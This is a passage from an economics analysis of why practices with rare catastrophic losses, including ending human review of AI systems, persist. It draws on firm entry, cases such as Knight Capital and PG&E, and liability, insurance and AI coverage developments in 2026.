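If ten firms enter with the practice each year, 10% of users fail annually, and no one copies the practice or gives it up, the number of users settles at 100. The practice persists even though each firm using it lasts only about ten years on average. If every twenty users also inspire one imitator a year, the number settles at 200. If the imitation rate *b* is larger than the failure rate *h* plus the abandonment rate *c*, the practice spreads until there are no firms left to adopt it.

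Failures alone can't permanently eliminate the practice while new users keep arriving. Doubling the hazard from 10% to 20% in the first case still leaves 50 users. If all users fail at once, the number drops to zero after each disaster and then climbs by ten a year until the next one. With a 10% hazard, the long-run average is still about 100.

Entrants are often small, so their share of capital may matter more than their number. At a 10% hazard with fatal failures, autonomous firms' capital shrinks by about 4.8% a year relative to supervised firms' capital. Without entrants, its share of the industry's total would fall almost to zero. If new autonomous firms arrive each year with capital equal to 1% of what supervised firms hold, that share settles at about 17%.

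People may keep entering a market even when they know most entrants lose money. In an experiment that the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published in 1999, participants chose whether to enter a market in which only the top-ranked entrants made a profit. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill than when it depended on chance. Most entrants expected the group to lose money overall but thought they would make a profit themselves. Founders who blame a firm's failure on its managers rather than its practice may be just as confident that they can make the practice work.

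### Thinly capitalized insurers in Florida

A Florida home insurer with little capital collects premiums every year, but a major hurricane can bankrupt it. *When Insurers Exit* (Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2024) found that as disaster losses grew, traditional insurers withdrew from the riskiest areas and weaker ones replaced them. The newcomers were smaller and had less capital relative to their risks, and most sold insurance in only one state. Their market share rose from almost nothing in the 1990s to more than half in 2018.

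Over a decade, 19% of these insurers entered rehabilitation, a legal process for insurers in financial trouble, while none of the traditional insurers did. That is roughly 2% a year, so one new company a year for every fifty in business would replace the failures.

One of them, Magnolia, began operating in Florida in April 2008 with an "A" rating. By the end of that year it had taken over more than 100,000 policies from the state's insurer of last resort, many of them on the coast. Its claims came to 47% of premiums instead of the 25% it had forecast, and its own insurance against large losses also cost much more than planned. Magnolia went into liquidation in April 2010, although no hurricane had made landfall in Florida during those two years. Its thin capital had left it vulnerable to ordinary mistakes as well as catastrophes.

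A rating agency and the state of Florida made it easier for these companies to enter. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, require each home's insurer to have a high enough rating. The newcomers got theirs from Demotech, a newer rating agency. Sastry and colleagues estimate that most would not have qualified under the methods of AM Best, a traditional agency. Florida also encouraged private insurers to take over policies from the state's insurer, and more than 95% of the companies that did so were rated by Demotech.

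Failures may even make room for more weak insurers. When an insurer fails, the surviving companies in the state have to help pay its customers' claims. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, found that well-capitalized insurers respond by limiting the insurance they sell there. Some weak insurers are existing companies that have reorganized as smaller firms with less capital to absorb catastrophes, according to *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026). Sastry told Columbia Business School that similar problems are appearing in Iowa, California, Louisiana and Texas.

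Recklessness partly explains why these practices return, but so does demand. Homeowners with mortgages need insurance, and a fragile insurer may be better than none in the years when it can pay. Still, the companies that took over the riskiest business were the least able to survive a bad year.

### Industries that remembered

Some industries have acted on the lessons of a disaster for decades. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. In response, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

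The utilities had a strong reason to police each other, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. When a failure hurts only the firm responsible, competitors have less reason to prevent it and may even welcome it.

American power reactors have since run for about 4,500 reactor-years without another meltdown. If the hazard has stayed constant, the rule of three puts it below about 0.07% per reactor per year. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed to this record. The system also missed at least one serious danger for years. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel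 lining to hold back the pressure.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which spread after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, is a less encouraging example. In its early years in the United States, it had no outside inspections or meaningful penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers. They measured pollution, not the risk of another Bhopal, but their results suggest that shared standards do little without enforcement.

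Nuclear power was also unusually hard to enter. A new operator needed a federal license and billions of dollars, and American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for nearly three decades after the accident. The people who ran the plants therefore worked mostly for companies where people remembered it. A software company or an investment fund can open within months, and its founders may never have heard of the last firm that failed the same way.

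## Do firms survive their own catastrophic failures?

New firms can revive a ruinous practice after its earlier users have failed, but many firms that use it never fail. A disaster selects against a practice only if it removes the firm or makes the firm change, and large firms often avoid both.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares when its software went wrong on August 1, 2012. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2013), traced the cause to 2005, when Knight moved some code in the program that sent out customers' orders. The change broke an old function that the firm no longer used but had never deleted. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some of the orders on August 1 set off the broken function. The program no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes, it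 sent out more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Ninety-seven automated emails about an error had gone out before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

Knight first put the loss at $440 million, but the final figure was above $460 million. Knight Capital's accounts show $1.46 billion of capital at the end of 2011, so the failure destroyed about 30% of it. In the two-firm example, a loss has to reach about 93% to reverse the ranking, yet a 30% loss nearly put Knight out of business. The loss was almost as large as the firm's cash at the end of 2011. In a notice the following week, Knight Capital (2012) described a loss of confidence among customers and trading partners that turned into a liquidity crisis. According to WatersTechnology's *KnightCo Looms, But First, Some History* (2012), the SEC would not let the firm cancel the trades, and a government bailout was not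 possible.

Six investment and trading firms rescued Knight within days, putting in $400 million for shares at about $1.50 each, which gave them 73% of the company (HousingWire). Two large brokerages started sending orders to Knight again almost immediately, and the chief executive said in an interview that the new investors supported him and his team (Arab News, *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*, 2012). In December, Getco, a rival that had joined the rescue, agreed to buy Knight for $3.75 a share (AP, 2012). Another rival, Virtu, had also bid.

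Knight's shares closed at $10.33 the day before the failure. A shareholder who held until the sale lost about 64%, while the rescuers more than doubled their money in four months. Another firm that traded by computer bought the business, so the failure moved hardly any capital out of automated trading.

Even the shareholders' loss was small by the standards of the growth calculation. With a rescue each time, the autonomous firm could lose 64% of its capital in every failure and still outgrow the supervised firm, as long as failures came less often than about once every twenty years.

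### Seven famous failures

The table compares Knight with six other well-known cases. The losses are approximate and leave out the fall in the share price.

| Firm and failure | Direct loss | Capital beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, trading software, 2012 | $460 million | $1.46 billion | Private rescue, then sale to a rival |
| BP, Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | $65 billion before tax, over about eight years | $102 billion | Sold assets and stayed independent |
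| Union Carbide, Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | $470 million settlement | Shares worth $3.5 billion | Sold major businesses; Dow Chemical bought the rest in 2001 |
| TEPCO, Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | ¥23 trillion, including cleanup | ¥2.5 trillion | State took control; still operating |
| PG&E, California wildfires, 2015–2018 | $25.5 billion in settlements | $19 billion | Bankrupt in 2019, out of bankruptcy in 2020 |
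| Boeing, two 737 MAX crashes, 2018–2019 | $18.6 billion by the end of 2019 | Shares worth about $240 billion | Replaced its chief executive, borrowed heavily and survived |
| Arthur Andersen, Enron audit, 2001–2002 | $500,000 fine | Partnership with $9.3 billion in yearly revenue | Clients left; stopped auditing public companies in 2002 |

The cases in the table suggest what a firm's survival depends on, but we can't use them to estimate what share of firms survive a disaster, because famous cases aren't a representative sample. People remember them because the firm was large or the damage was terrible, and large firms have more assets to sell and more lenders to turn to. A small contractor that closes after a fatal accident rarely makes the national news.

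Losses relative to capital do not by themselves explain the outcomes. Andersen paid by far the smallest sum and was the only firm whose main business ended. Fukushima cost about nine times TEPCO's capital, yet TEPCO still supplies electricity to Tokyo.

Survival also depends on how quickly a firm has to pay. BP's loss was about 64% of its capital, a much larger share than Knight's, but BP could pay over many years from oil income and asset sales, while Knight had to find money within days. A firm may survive a large loss spread over years more easily than a smaller one due almost immediately.

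A firm's survival also depends heavily on whether its customers can leave. Andersen's clients were paying for an auditor that investors trusted, and they could choose among four other large firms. Many left soon after prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice in March 2002, before it was convicted. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

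Most PG&E customers had no other company to run their power lines. Airlines angry with Boeing could turn only to Airbus, which already had years of orders to fill. Aon's *Respecting the Grey Swan*, a study by the risk researcher Deborah Pretty, estimates that Boeing lost half its value relative to the market, or about $125 billion, in the year after the second crash. That year ended on March 9, 2020, when the pandemic was already hurting airlines, so the crashes probably don't account for all of the loss.

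### Rescue and bankruptcy

TEPCO survived because the Japanese government rescued it. The state provided money for compensation and took a majority of the voting rights in 2012, by which time TEPCO's shares had lost more than 90% of their value. Somebody had to supply the power and clean up the plant, and the government chose TEPCO to do both. A rescue like this stops market selection from removing the firm.

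Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily eliminate a firm. In the United States, a bankrupt company can close and sell its assets, or it can keep operating while a court reorganizes its debts. PG&E kept operating. Its power lines stayed in use throughout, and its shareholders kept a reduced stake.

A failure that ruins the owners may therefore only set the practice back. Suppose a failure wipes out the autonomous firm's shareholders, and its creditors take over a business that still has half its capital. That business can still outgrow the supervised firm in the long run. The new owners could bring back human review, but they would see the same profitable ordinary years that persuaded the old owners to drop it.

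A firm's practices can also continue after the firm is gone. Many of Andersen's partners and staff moved to the remaining accounting firms, some as whole teams. Critics had blamed Andersen's leniency toward Enron partly on the consulting work it also sold to Enron. Other auditors had sold consulting to their audit clients too, and it was mainly a law passed in July 2002 that restricted the practice.

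### What share prices show

Event studies give a broader view than famous cases. Researchers estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market and count any extra fall around the date of a disaster as the disaster's effect. The fall should reflect everything investors expect the disaster to cost the company after insurance, including lost customers and future lawsuits.

Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries from 1990 to 2005, involving 38 listed companies. Half of the explosions killed or seriously injured at least one person. On average, the companies lost 1.3% of their market value over two days, or $306 million. Each additional death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of about $164 million, and a toxic chemical release with a further $1 billion,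 though the $1 billion estimate is very uncertain.

Companies lost only a small part of their value at first, even after the worst accidents in the sample. BP lost around 3% after an explosion at a refinery in Texas killed 15 workers in 2005, and Total lost about the same after an explosion at its Toulouse plant killed about 30 people in 2001. But losses from pollution grew with time. Six months after an accident, companies that had released toxic chemicals had lost about 12 percentage points more than the others, allowing for other differences. By comparison, Union Carbide lost 27% in the month after Bhopal.

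These losses are too small to give shareholders much reason to insist on prevention. If an explosion costs them $306 million and has a 2% chance of happening each year, avoiding it is worth about $6 million a year to them. A company worth tens of billions could easily save more than that by cutting maintenance.

The losses after data breaches look similar. Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, collected 307 attacks on 224 American companies between 2005 and 2017. In the 165 attacks for which they could measure the market's reaction, the company's shares fell by an average of 0.8% over three days. The average was 1.1% when the attackers took financial information, such as credit card numbers. Competitors' shares also fell, by almost 0.4%, perhaps because investors realized that those companies could be attacked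 too. Market selection depends on a company's loss relative to its competitors, which was only about half a percentage point.

Some estimates are much larger. In an article on cyberattacks, DiSabatino (2025) cites an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that a company's share value falls by 27% on average after an attack that damages its reputation. The estimate covers only attacks that did such damage, so it can't be the average for all attacks. Aon sells insurance and advice on these risks.

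### Recoverers and non-recoverers

The best-known studies of share prices after disasters are by Rory Knight and Deborah Pretty, who began publishing them at Oxford in 1996 with a sample of 15 corporate catastrophes. They found that companies split into "recoverers", whose shares soon regained their value, and "non-recoverers", whose shares kept falling. According to the summary in *Measuring the effect* (Kippenberger, 1999), a high death toll and doubts about whether management was to blame set the non-recoverers apart, while catastrophe insurance made little difference.

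*Protecting Value in the Face of Mass Fatality Events* (Oxford Metrica, 2005) summarizes later work in which the gap between the two groups after a year was 25 percentage points for crises in general and 50 for disasters with many deaths. Oxford Metrica attributes the gap mostly to how well senior managers handled the crisis.

The gap is less impressive than it sounds, because the groups were defined by their returns. If ordinary companies that had no disaster earned annual returns averaging zero relative to the market, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, sorting them afterwards into gainers and losers would produce a gap of about 40 points. To show that good management causes recovery, researchers would have to rate the managers before knowing what happened to the shares.

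The sample also leaves out some of the firms that matter most for selection. Oxford Metrica lists 22 air disasters but could analyze the shares of only 12 of the companies involved. The others were private firms, national carriers and one airline that had gone bankrupt.

Averages over all the companies are more informative. Pretty's study for Aon covers 300 crises over 40 years, including scandals and product failures as well as accidents. A year later, the companies were worth 8% less on average than the market's movements would predict. At their lowest point during the year, 36 of the 300, or about one in eight, had lost more than half their value.

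### Banks that were hit twice

A firm that survives a catastrophic loss might still learn from it and drop the practice that caused it. Banks offer a good test because they went through two similar crises within ten years. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt, investors rushed to sell risky assets, and American bank shares fell sharply. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, compared the losses of 347 banks in that crisis with their losses between July 2007 and December 2008. If the banks had learned, those hit hardest in the first crisis should have done relatively well in the second.

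Banks whose shares did worse in the 1998 crisis also did worse in the crisis of 2007–2008. For each percentage point that a bank's shares had lost in 1998, they lost about 0.66 points a year more in the later crisis. Allowing for size and other differences, a bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation below average did about 6 points a year worse in 2007–2008. One standard deviation more leverage (borrowing relative to the bank's own capital) went with a loss of 7 points, so a bank's 1998 return predicted its performance in the later crisis almost as well as its leverage did.

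The banks hit harder in 1998 were also more likely to fail. Of all 347 banks, 26 (7.5%) failed by the end of 2009, and a 1998 return one standard deviation lower raised the probability of failure by about 5 percentage points.

Stubborn chief executives don't explain the link between banks' losses in 1998 and their losses a decade later. The pattern was no different in the 43% of banks where the same person was in charge in 1998 and 2006. The link also wasn't just a matter of some bank shares always being weak. Returns in late 1997, when American banks had no comparable crisis, didn't predict losses ten years later, and losses in 1998 didn't predict returns in the calm years of 2005 and 2006.

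Fifty-one banks were in the worst-performing third in both crises, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues think the cause was how these banks did business. Before the second crisis, they grew about 70% faster than other banks and borrowed 18% of their funds for less than a year, compared with 8.5% at other banks. They had also grown faster and relied more on short-term borrowing before 1998.

However, more than half of the banks in the worst third in 1998 were not in it in the next crisis. About 39 banks would have been in the worst third both times by chance if the two crises had been unrelated. The link between a bank's performance in the two crises also appeared only among the larger half of the banks. Fahlenbrach and colleagues caution that some banks may have moved into assets that seemed safer and then turned out badly. Others may have decided that the profits in good years were worth an occasional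 crisis, which would be a choice rather than a failure to learn.

Executives' statements about what they learned from one crisis are not much of a guide to whether their firms will survive a later one. In March 2008, the head of Lehman Brothers said that "we learned a ton" in 1998, and the bank went bankrupt six months later. A senior executive at Credit Suisse credited the lessons of 1998 for its relatively good results in the 2008 crisis, but in 2023 customers withdrew their money so fast that the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS. The hedge fund at the center of the 1998 crisis, Long-Term Capital Management, lost 44% of its capital in one month, and 14 banks paid about $3.6 billion to prevent a sudden collapse. Its founder, John Meriwether, opened a new fund with similar strategies the next year and closed it in 2009, after it had also lost about 44%.

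### Firms that did change

Other firms have changed after a disaster. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost customers' financial information in cyberattacks with similar companies that hadn't been attacked. In the three years after the attack, the victims' boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risks across the whole firm. The boards also cut the share of the chief executive's pay that came from bonuses and stock options, and increased the share that came from stock the executive couldn't sell immediately. These changes reduce the reward for taking risks, but they don't show that the companies became harder to attack.

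The space industry provides better evidence of results. In a 2010 study of rocket launches around the world, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organizations improved more after their failures than after their successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. Launch failures are frequent enough to learn from, and engineers usually find out what went wrong, but neither is true of many rare disasters.

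Firms may also fix the particular fault that hurt them and leave the wider problem alone. The SEC found that Knight had reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents and hadn't looked hard enough for their root causes. BP promised to reform its safety practices after the Texas refinery explosion, five years before Deepwater Horizon. In 2015, a Brazilian mining-waste dam run by a business half-owned by the mining company Vale collapsed and killed 19 people. In 2019, one of Vale's own dams collapsed and killed 270. Vale announced only after the second collapse that it would take all its dams of that design out of service.

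PG&E changed one important practice only after several disasters. Within months after the company left bankruptcy in 2020, its lines started a fire that killed four people, and in 2021 they started another that burned almost a million acres. The company then set many of its lines to switch off within a tenth of a second when something touched them. It reported about two-thirds fewer fires from those lines in 2022, but the change also caused more power cuts.

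Exxon went further after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. It introduced a single set of safety rules for all its operations and audited its managers against them. In 2006, it abandoned Blackbeard, an extremely deep well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, because the pressure had become alarming. Exxon had spent nearly $200 million on the well, and some in the industry mocked it as timid. McMoRan, a much smaller company that could never have paid for a spill like BP's, took over the well and drilled about 3,000 feet deeper in 2008 without a blowout.

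## Can liability and insurance make firms pay for rare losses in advance?

If McMoRan's well had blown out as BP's did, most of the cost would have fallen on other people. Liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes, but only after the harm has happened and only if the company still has money. Liability insurance can bring the payment forward, because an insurer that knows the odds charges for the risk every year. A practice that carries a rare catastrophic loss then looks expensive before the loss happens.

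### A rare loss as a yearly cost

A fair premium equals the expected loss, which is the hazard multiplied by the amount insured. If a severe failure would cost the autonomous firm all its capital, a 2% hazard makes the fair premium 2% of capital a year. Paying it cuts the firm's growth in ordinary years from 10% to 8%, which is still twice the supervised firm's 4%. Real premiums are higher because insurers also charge for expenses, profit and the reserves they hold.

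The premium matters more when a failure harms other people and the firm has to insure all of that harm.

| Insured loss, relative to the firm's capital | Fair premium | Ordinary growth after a fair premium | Ordinary growth if the insurer charges 1.5 times the fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| 2 times | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| 3 times | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 times | 10% | 0% | −5% |

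If the harm is five times the firm's capital, the supervised firm pulls ahead in the first year instead of only after a failure that could take decades to occur. The $10 million premium would also wipe out the year's profit at a $100 million firm, so a manager who had earned a $600,000 bonus for ending human review would now get no bonus.

Insurance can also keep a risky practice going. If every failure is fatal, the uninsured autonomous firm has a long-run growth rate of minus infinity. With fair insurance that replaces its capital after a failure, the rate is 0.075, nearly twice the supervised firm's. The autonomous firm then needs about 61 years instead of 41 to reach ten times its rival's size, but it can survive a failure. Continuing the practice seems right if the premium covers all the harm, because the practice then saves more than it costs.

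### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if the harm it causes exceeds its assets, so that it can't pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such firms take too little care, do too much dangerous business and have little reason to buy full insurance.

Suppose the autonomous firm has $100 million and a failure would do $500 million of harm to others. With a 2% chance of failure each year, the expected harm is $10 million a year. Human review would prevent it for about $6 million a year, so review is worth having. But the owners can lose only their $100 million, so their expected loss is $2 million a year. Ending review therefore gains them $4 million a year on average, while leaving potential victims with an expected $8 million a year in uncompensated harm.

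The same owners have little reason to buy $500 million of cover voluntarily. It would cost them $10 million a year and spare them an expected loss of only $2 million. The other $8 million would go toward compensating people the firm could not otherwise have paid. Raising the damages to $1 billion wouldn't help, because the firm would still have only $100 million.

Limited liability makes this easier to arrange because shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. A large company can therefore put dangerous work into a small subsidiary or hire a small contractor to do it. Owners can also pay out the profits every year, leaving less for future victims. Competition may even favor firms with little capital, since a rival that could pay the full $500 million has to count the whole $10 million as a cost of the same practice.

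### Why the price may be wrong

Insurers have the same short, clean records as everyone else. After fifty firm-years without a failure, the annual chance of failure could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The fair annual premium for harm of five times capital could then be anything from almost nothing to 29% of capital. If several insurers guess at the risk and customers choose the lowest premium, the most optimistic insurer tends to win the business. Its results will look excellent until the loss comes, like those of a fund that sells crash insurance.

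Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. An insurer can reduce this by making the customer bear part of each loss or by offering a discount for human review, but the discount works only if the insurer can check that the review still happens. If every firm pays the same premium, a firm that keeps its review pays for both the review and its competitors' risk.

Failures that hit many firms at once are even harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 autonomous firms for $100 million each, and each firm has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. Expected claims are then $2 billion a year. If the firms fail independently, about 20 fail in a typical year and more than 40 almost never do, so premiums equal to expected claims, plus $2 billion in reserves, are almost always enough. But a single event that makes all of them fail would leave the insurer owing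 $100 billion, or fifty years of those premiums.

Investors who supply those reserves want to be paid for the risk. If they require an extra 5% a year, the reserves add about 0.1% of the clients' capital to the premium when failures are independent and 4.9% when they are shared. In the shared case, the total premium of 6.9% would cut the autonomous firms' growth to 3.1%, below the supervised firms' 4%, even if the failures hurt nobody else. Insurers may refuse to cover such a risk.

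### AI insurance in late 2026

Many commercial insurers are preparing to refuse to cover AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions from ISO, which writes policy wording for American insurers. Under the broadest, a general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

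Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG, a large insurer, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. The exclusions can be very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because someone accused it of using AI.

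Cyber insurers have mostly stayed in the market. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are generally clarifying how existing policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. But some executives are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organizations, a risk an insurer can't diversify away.

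Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They sorted the threats into those that insurers explicitly cover, those that older policies may cover without mentioning AI, those that insurers exclude, and those beyond conventional private insurance. Cover under older policies, known as "silent" cover, does not discourage dangerous practices, because the firm has some protection but pays nothing extra for the danger.

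A few specialists do charge for it. Armilla AI offers cover of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays if a model performs worse than an agreed standard. The Armilla and AIUC limits are low for a catastrophe. If a failure would cause $500 million of harm and has a 2% chance of happening each year, the fair premium for a $50 million policy is only $1 million a year, which does not reflect the other $450 million of harm.

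AI developers have trouble buying enough cover too. Allen cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for some intellectual property claims. A customer that pays $1 million a year for a model may therefore have to bear almost all of a $500 million loss.

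Anthropic told investors about the insurance shortage in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before listing its shares. It warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). One insurer, or even the entire industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from such an incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also warned that delaying a model for more safety testing could weaken its competitive position.

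Companies list many dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. But the shortage of cover has already cost Anthropic money. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

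### Does the insurers' retreat slow adoption?

Allen's September 2026 paper, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the United States. While fire insurers offer cover to owners who follow safety rules, he argues that AI insurers are mostly withdrawing without offering similar terms, and that many companies will treat an activity they can't insure as almost illegal.

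There is some support for this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. But it also reports that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. The standard exclusions became available only in January 2026, so it is too early to measure their effect. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worries are exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market is likely to develop.

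Insurers' retreat probably affects firms unequally. Owners with a lot to lose may hold back from adopting when they can't get insurance, while a judgment-proof firm can adopt uninsured and save the premium. Exclusions could therefore slow adoption most among the firms best able to pay for a failure.

It is also uncertain whether more insurance would make firms more careful. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* credits cyber insurers' requirements with raising security across many companies. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that cyber insurance is not improving security behavior. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which Allen discusses, supports FDD's conclusion. It found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements were shallow and poorly enforced. Allen replies that the insurers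 never had good ways to see inside their customers' systems.

Allen's main remedy is to license independent organizations to inspect AI systems. Connecticut has authorized a pilot, starting in July 2027, in which passing an inspection would count as evidence in a company's favor in court. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea, funded Allen's paper. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. Allen answers that licensing and conflict-of-interest rules would prevent this. Even honest inspectors could miss a rare danger, though, and a certificate that reduced the firm's liability would then make it cheaper for the firm to take that risk.

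### Pricing one task at a time

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose that insurers use the record of an AI agent's actions to price each task it performs for a particular customer. One price per model would be misleading, because the same model might do no damage in a test environment but cause a large loss in a company's financial systems.

Software first sorts the actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores each action by how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The score for irreversibility multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. The task's total combines the average action with the worst ones. Fixed rules turn that total and the customer's circumstances into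 an expected claim:

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

Here *p* is the probability of a claim, *v* measures how clearly the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible the customer pays first, and *C* is the policy limit.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a $600,000 loss that the agent clearly caused. If the policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit, and the customer pays 20% of the amount within that limit, the insurer would pay $200,000, so the expected claim is $4,000. Because of the limit, the expected claim would still be $4,000 if the loss were $6 million. The premium also includes a charge based on the average claim in the worst 5% of cases, which Xu and colleagues use as their measure of tail loss.

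The same scores can trigger human review before an agent does something irreversible, if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. In a test on 1,000 records of AI agents doing programming tasks, this control cut tail losses by 72%, to about $3,100 per task, with 18.8% of the tasks reviewed. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same result by reviewing 51.3%. More accurate prices alone did not reduce tail losses, because a premium only changes who pays for them.

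A firm that pays such premiums has a reason to look for cheap controls. In the two-firm example, reviewing 18.8% of the work might reduce growth by about 1.1 percentage points instead of 6. If that review also cut the expected harm by 72%, the fair premium for harm of five times capital would fall from 10% to 2.8%. The firm would then grow by about 6.1%, faster than under either full supervision or full autonomy with a 10% premium. This is only an illustration, because preventing costly programming mistakes is very different from preventing a catastrophe.

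AI agents have no history of settled claims, so Xu and colleagues assigned losses by rule, using public cases to set the dollar amounts. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules but not the dollar amounts. The benefit of human review is also partly an assumption. Before the conversion to dollars, the risk score ranked danger only moderately well, at 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

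The method also requires an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because otherwise past records aren't comparable. It doesn't remove the risk of a fault common to all customers, and Xu and colleagues show that adding customers never averages this risk away. In their simulations, better records alone did not keep the insurer solvent. Charging more for tail risk helped, but fewer customers then bought cover.

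### Testing in place of claims data

Trout and colleagues think AI changes too fast for insurers to wait for claims. They report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a claims history may describe systems that nobody uses anymore. They want insurers to set prices partly from performance tests and attempts to make the systems fail. They also want the industry to share incident data, agree on safety standards and policy wording, monitor customers and investigate failures. They compare this arrangement to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity.

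Testing can produce far more data than waiting for accidents. By the rule of three, 10,000 independent tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.03% per task. But a firm that runs a million tasks a year could still have 300 failures, and the testers may not have thought of the situation that causes the worst one.

Trout and colleagues believe that, with enough cooperation, companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. But for now they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply AI models. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so this exclusion would leave out one of the main risks that policyholders share. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, although the coauthors include academics and researchers from AI companies.

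### Punitive damages, compulsory cover and public backstops

Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages to charge firms for catastrophes they couldn't pay for. When a smaller accident showed that a firm had risked such a catastrophe, the court would add part of the unpayable harm to the damages. Suppose the firm with $100 million has fifty smaller accidents for every $500 million catastrophe. The catastrophe would leave $400 million unpaid, so the court would add $8 million to the damages for each smaller accident. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% a year, the firm averages one smaller accident a year and pays $8 million, which equals the expected yearly harm that its assets wouldn't cover.

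Courts would have to know that ratio, and few people do. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, which would rule out an $8 million award for a $100,000 accident. Firms might hide near misses to avoid the charge, and a defect that causes no small accidents would escape it.

Compulsory insurance would reach judgment-proof firms more directly. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require it of AI companies, as they do for nuclear plants. A firm that had to insure all $500 million of potential harm could not ignore the $8 million a year that its victims would otherwise bear. But Shavell's work shows that compulsory cover can make firms less careful if insurers can't observe their precautions, because the owners no longer risk their own assets. If no insurer will sell the required policy, the requirement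 amounts to a ban. Governments can also set the minimum too low and leave it there. American trucking companies carrying ordinary freight still need only $750,000 of cover, a figure that dates from the 1980s.

Governments have often helped cover catastrophes that private insurers would not cover alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators buy private insurance, and the whole industry contributes if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The government backs both layers. According to Allen, Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The industry layer would give AI companies a reason to police each other, as nuclear utilities do.

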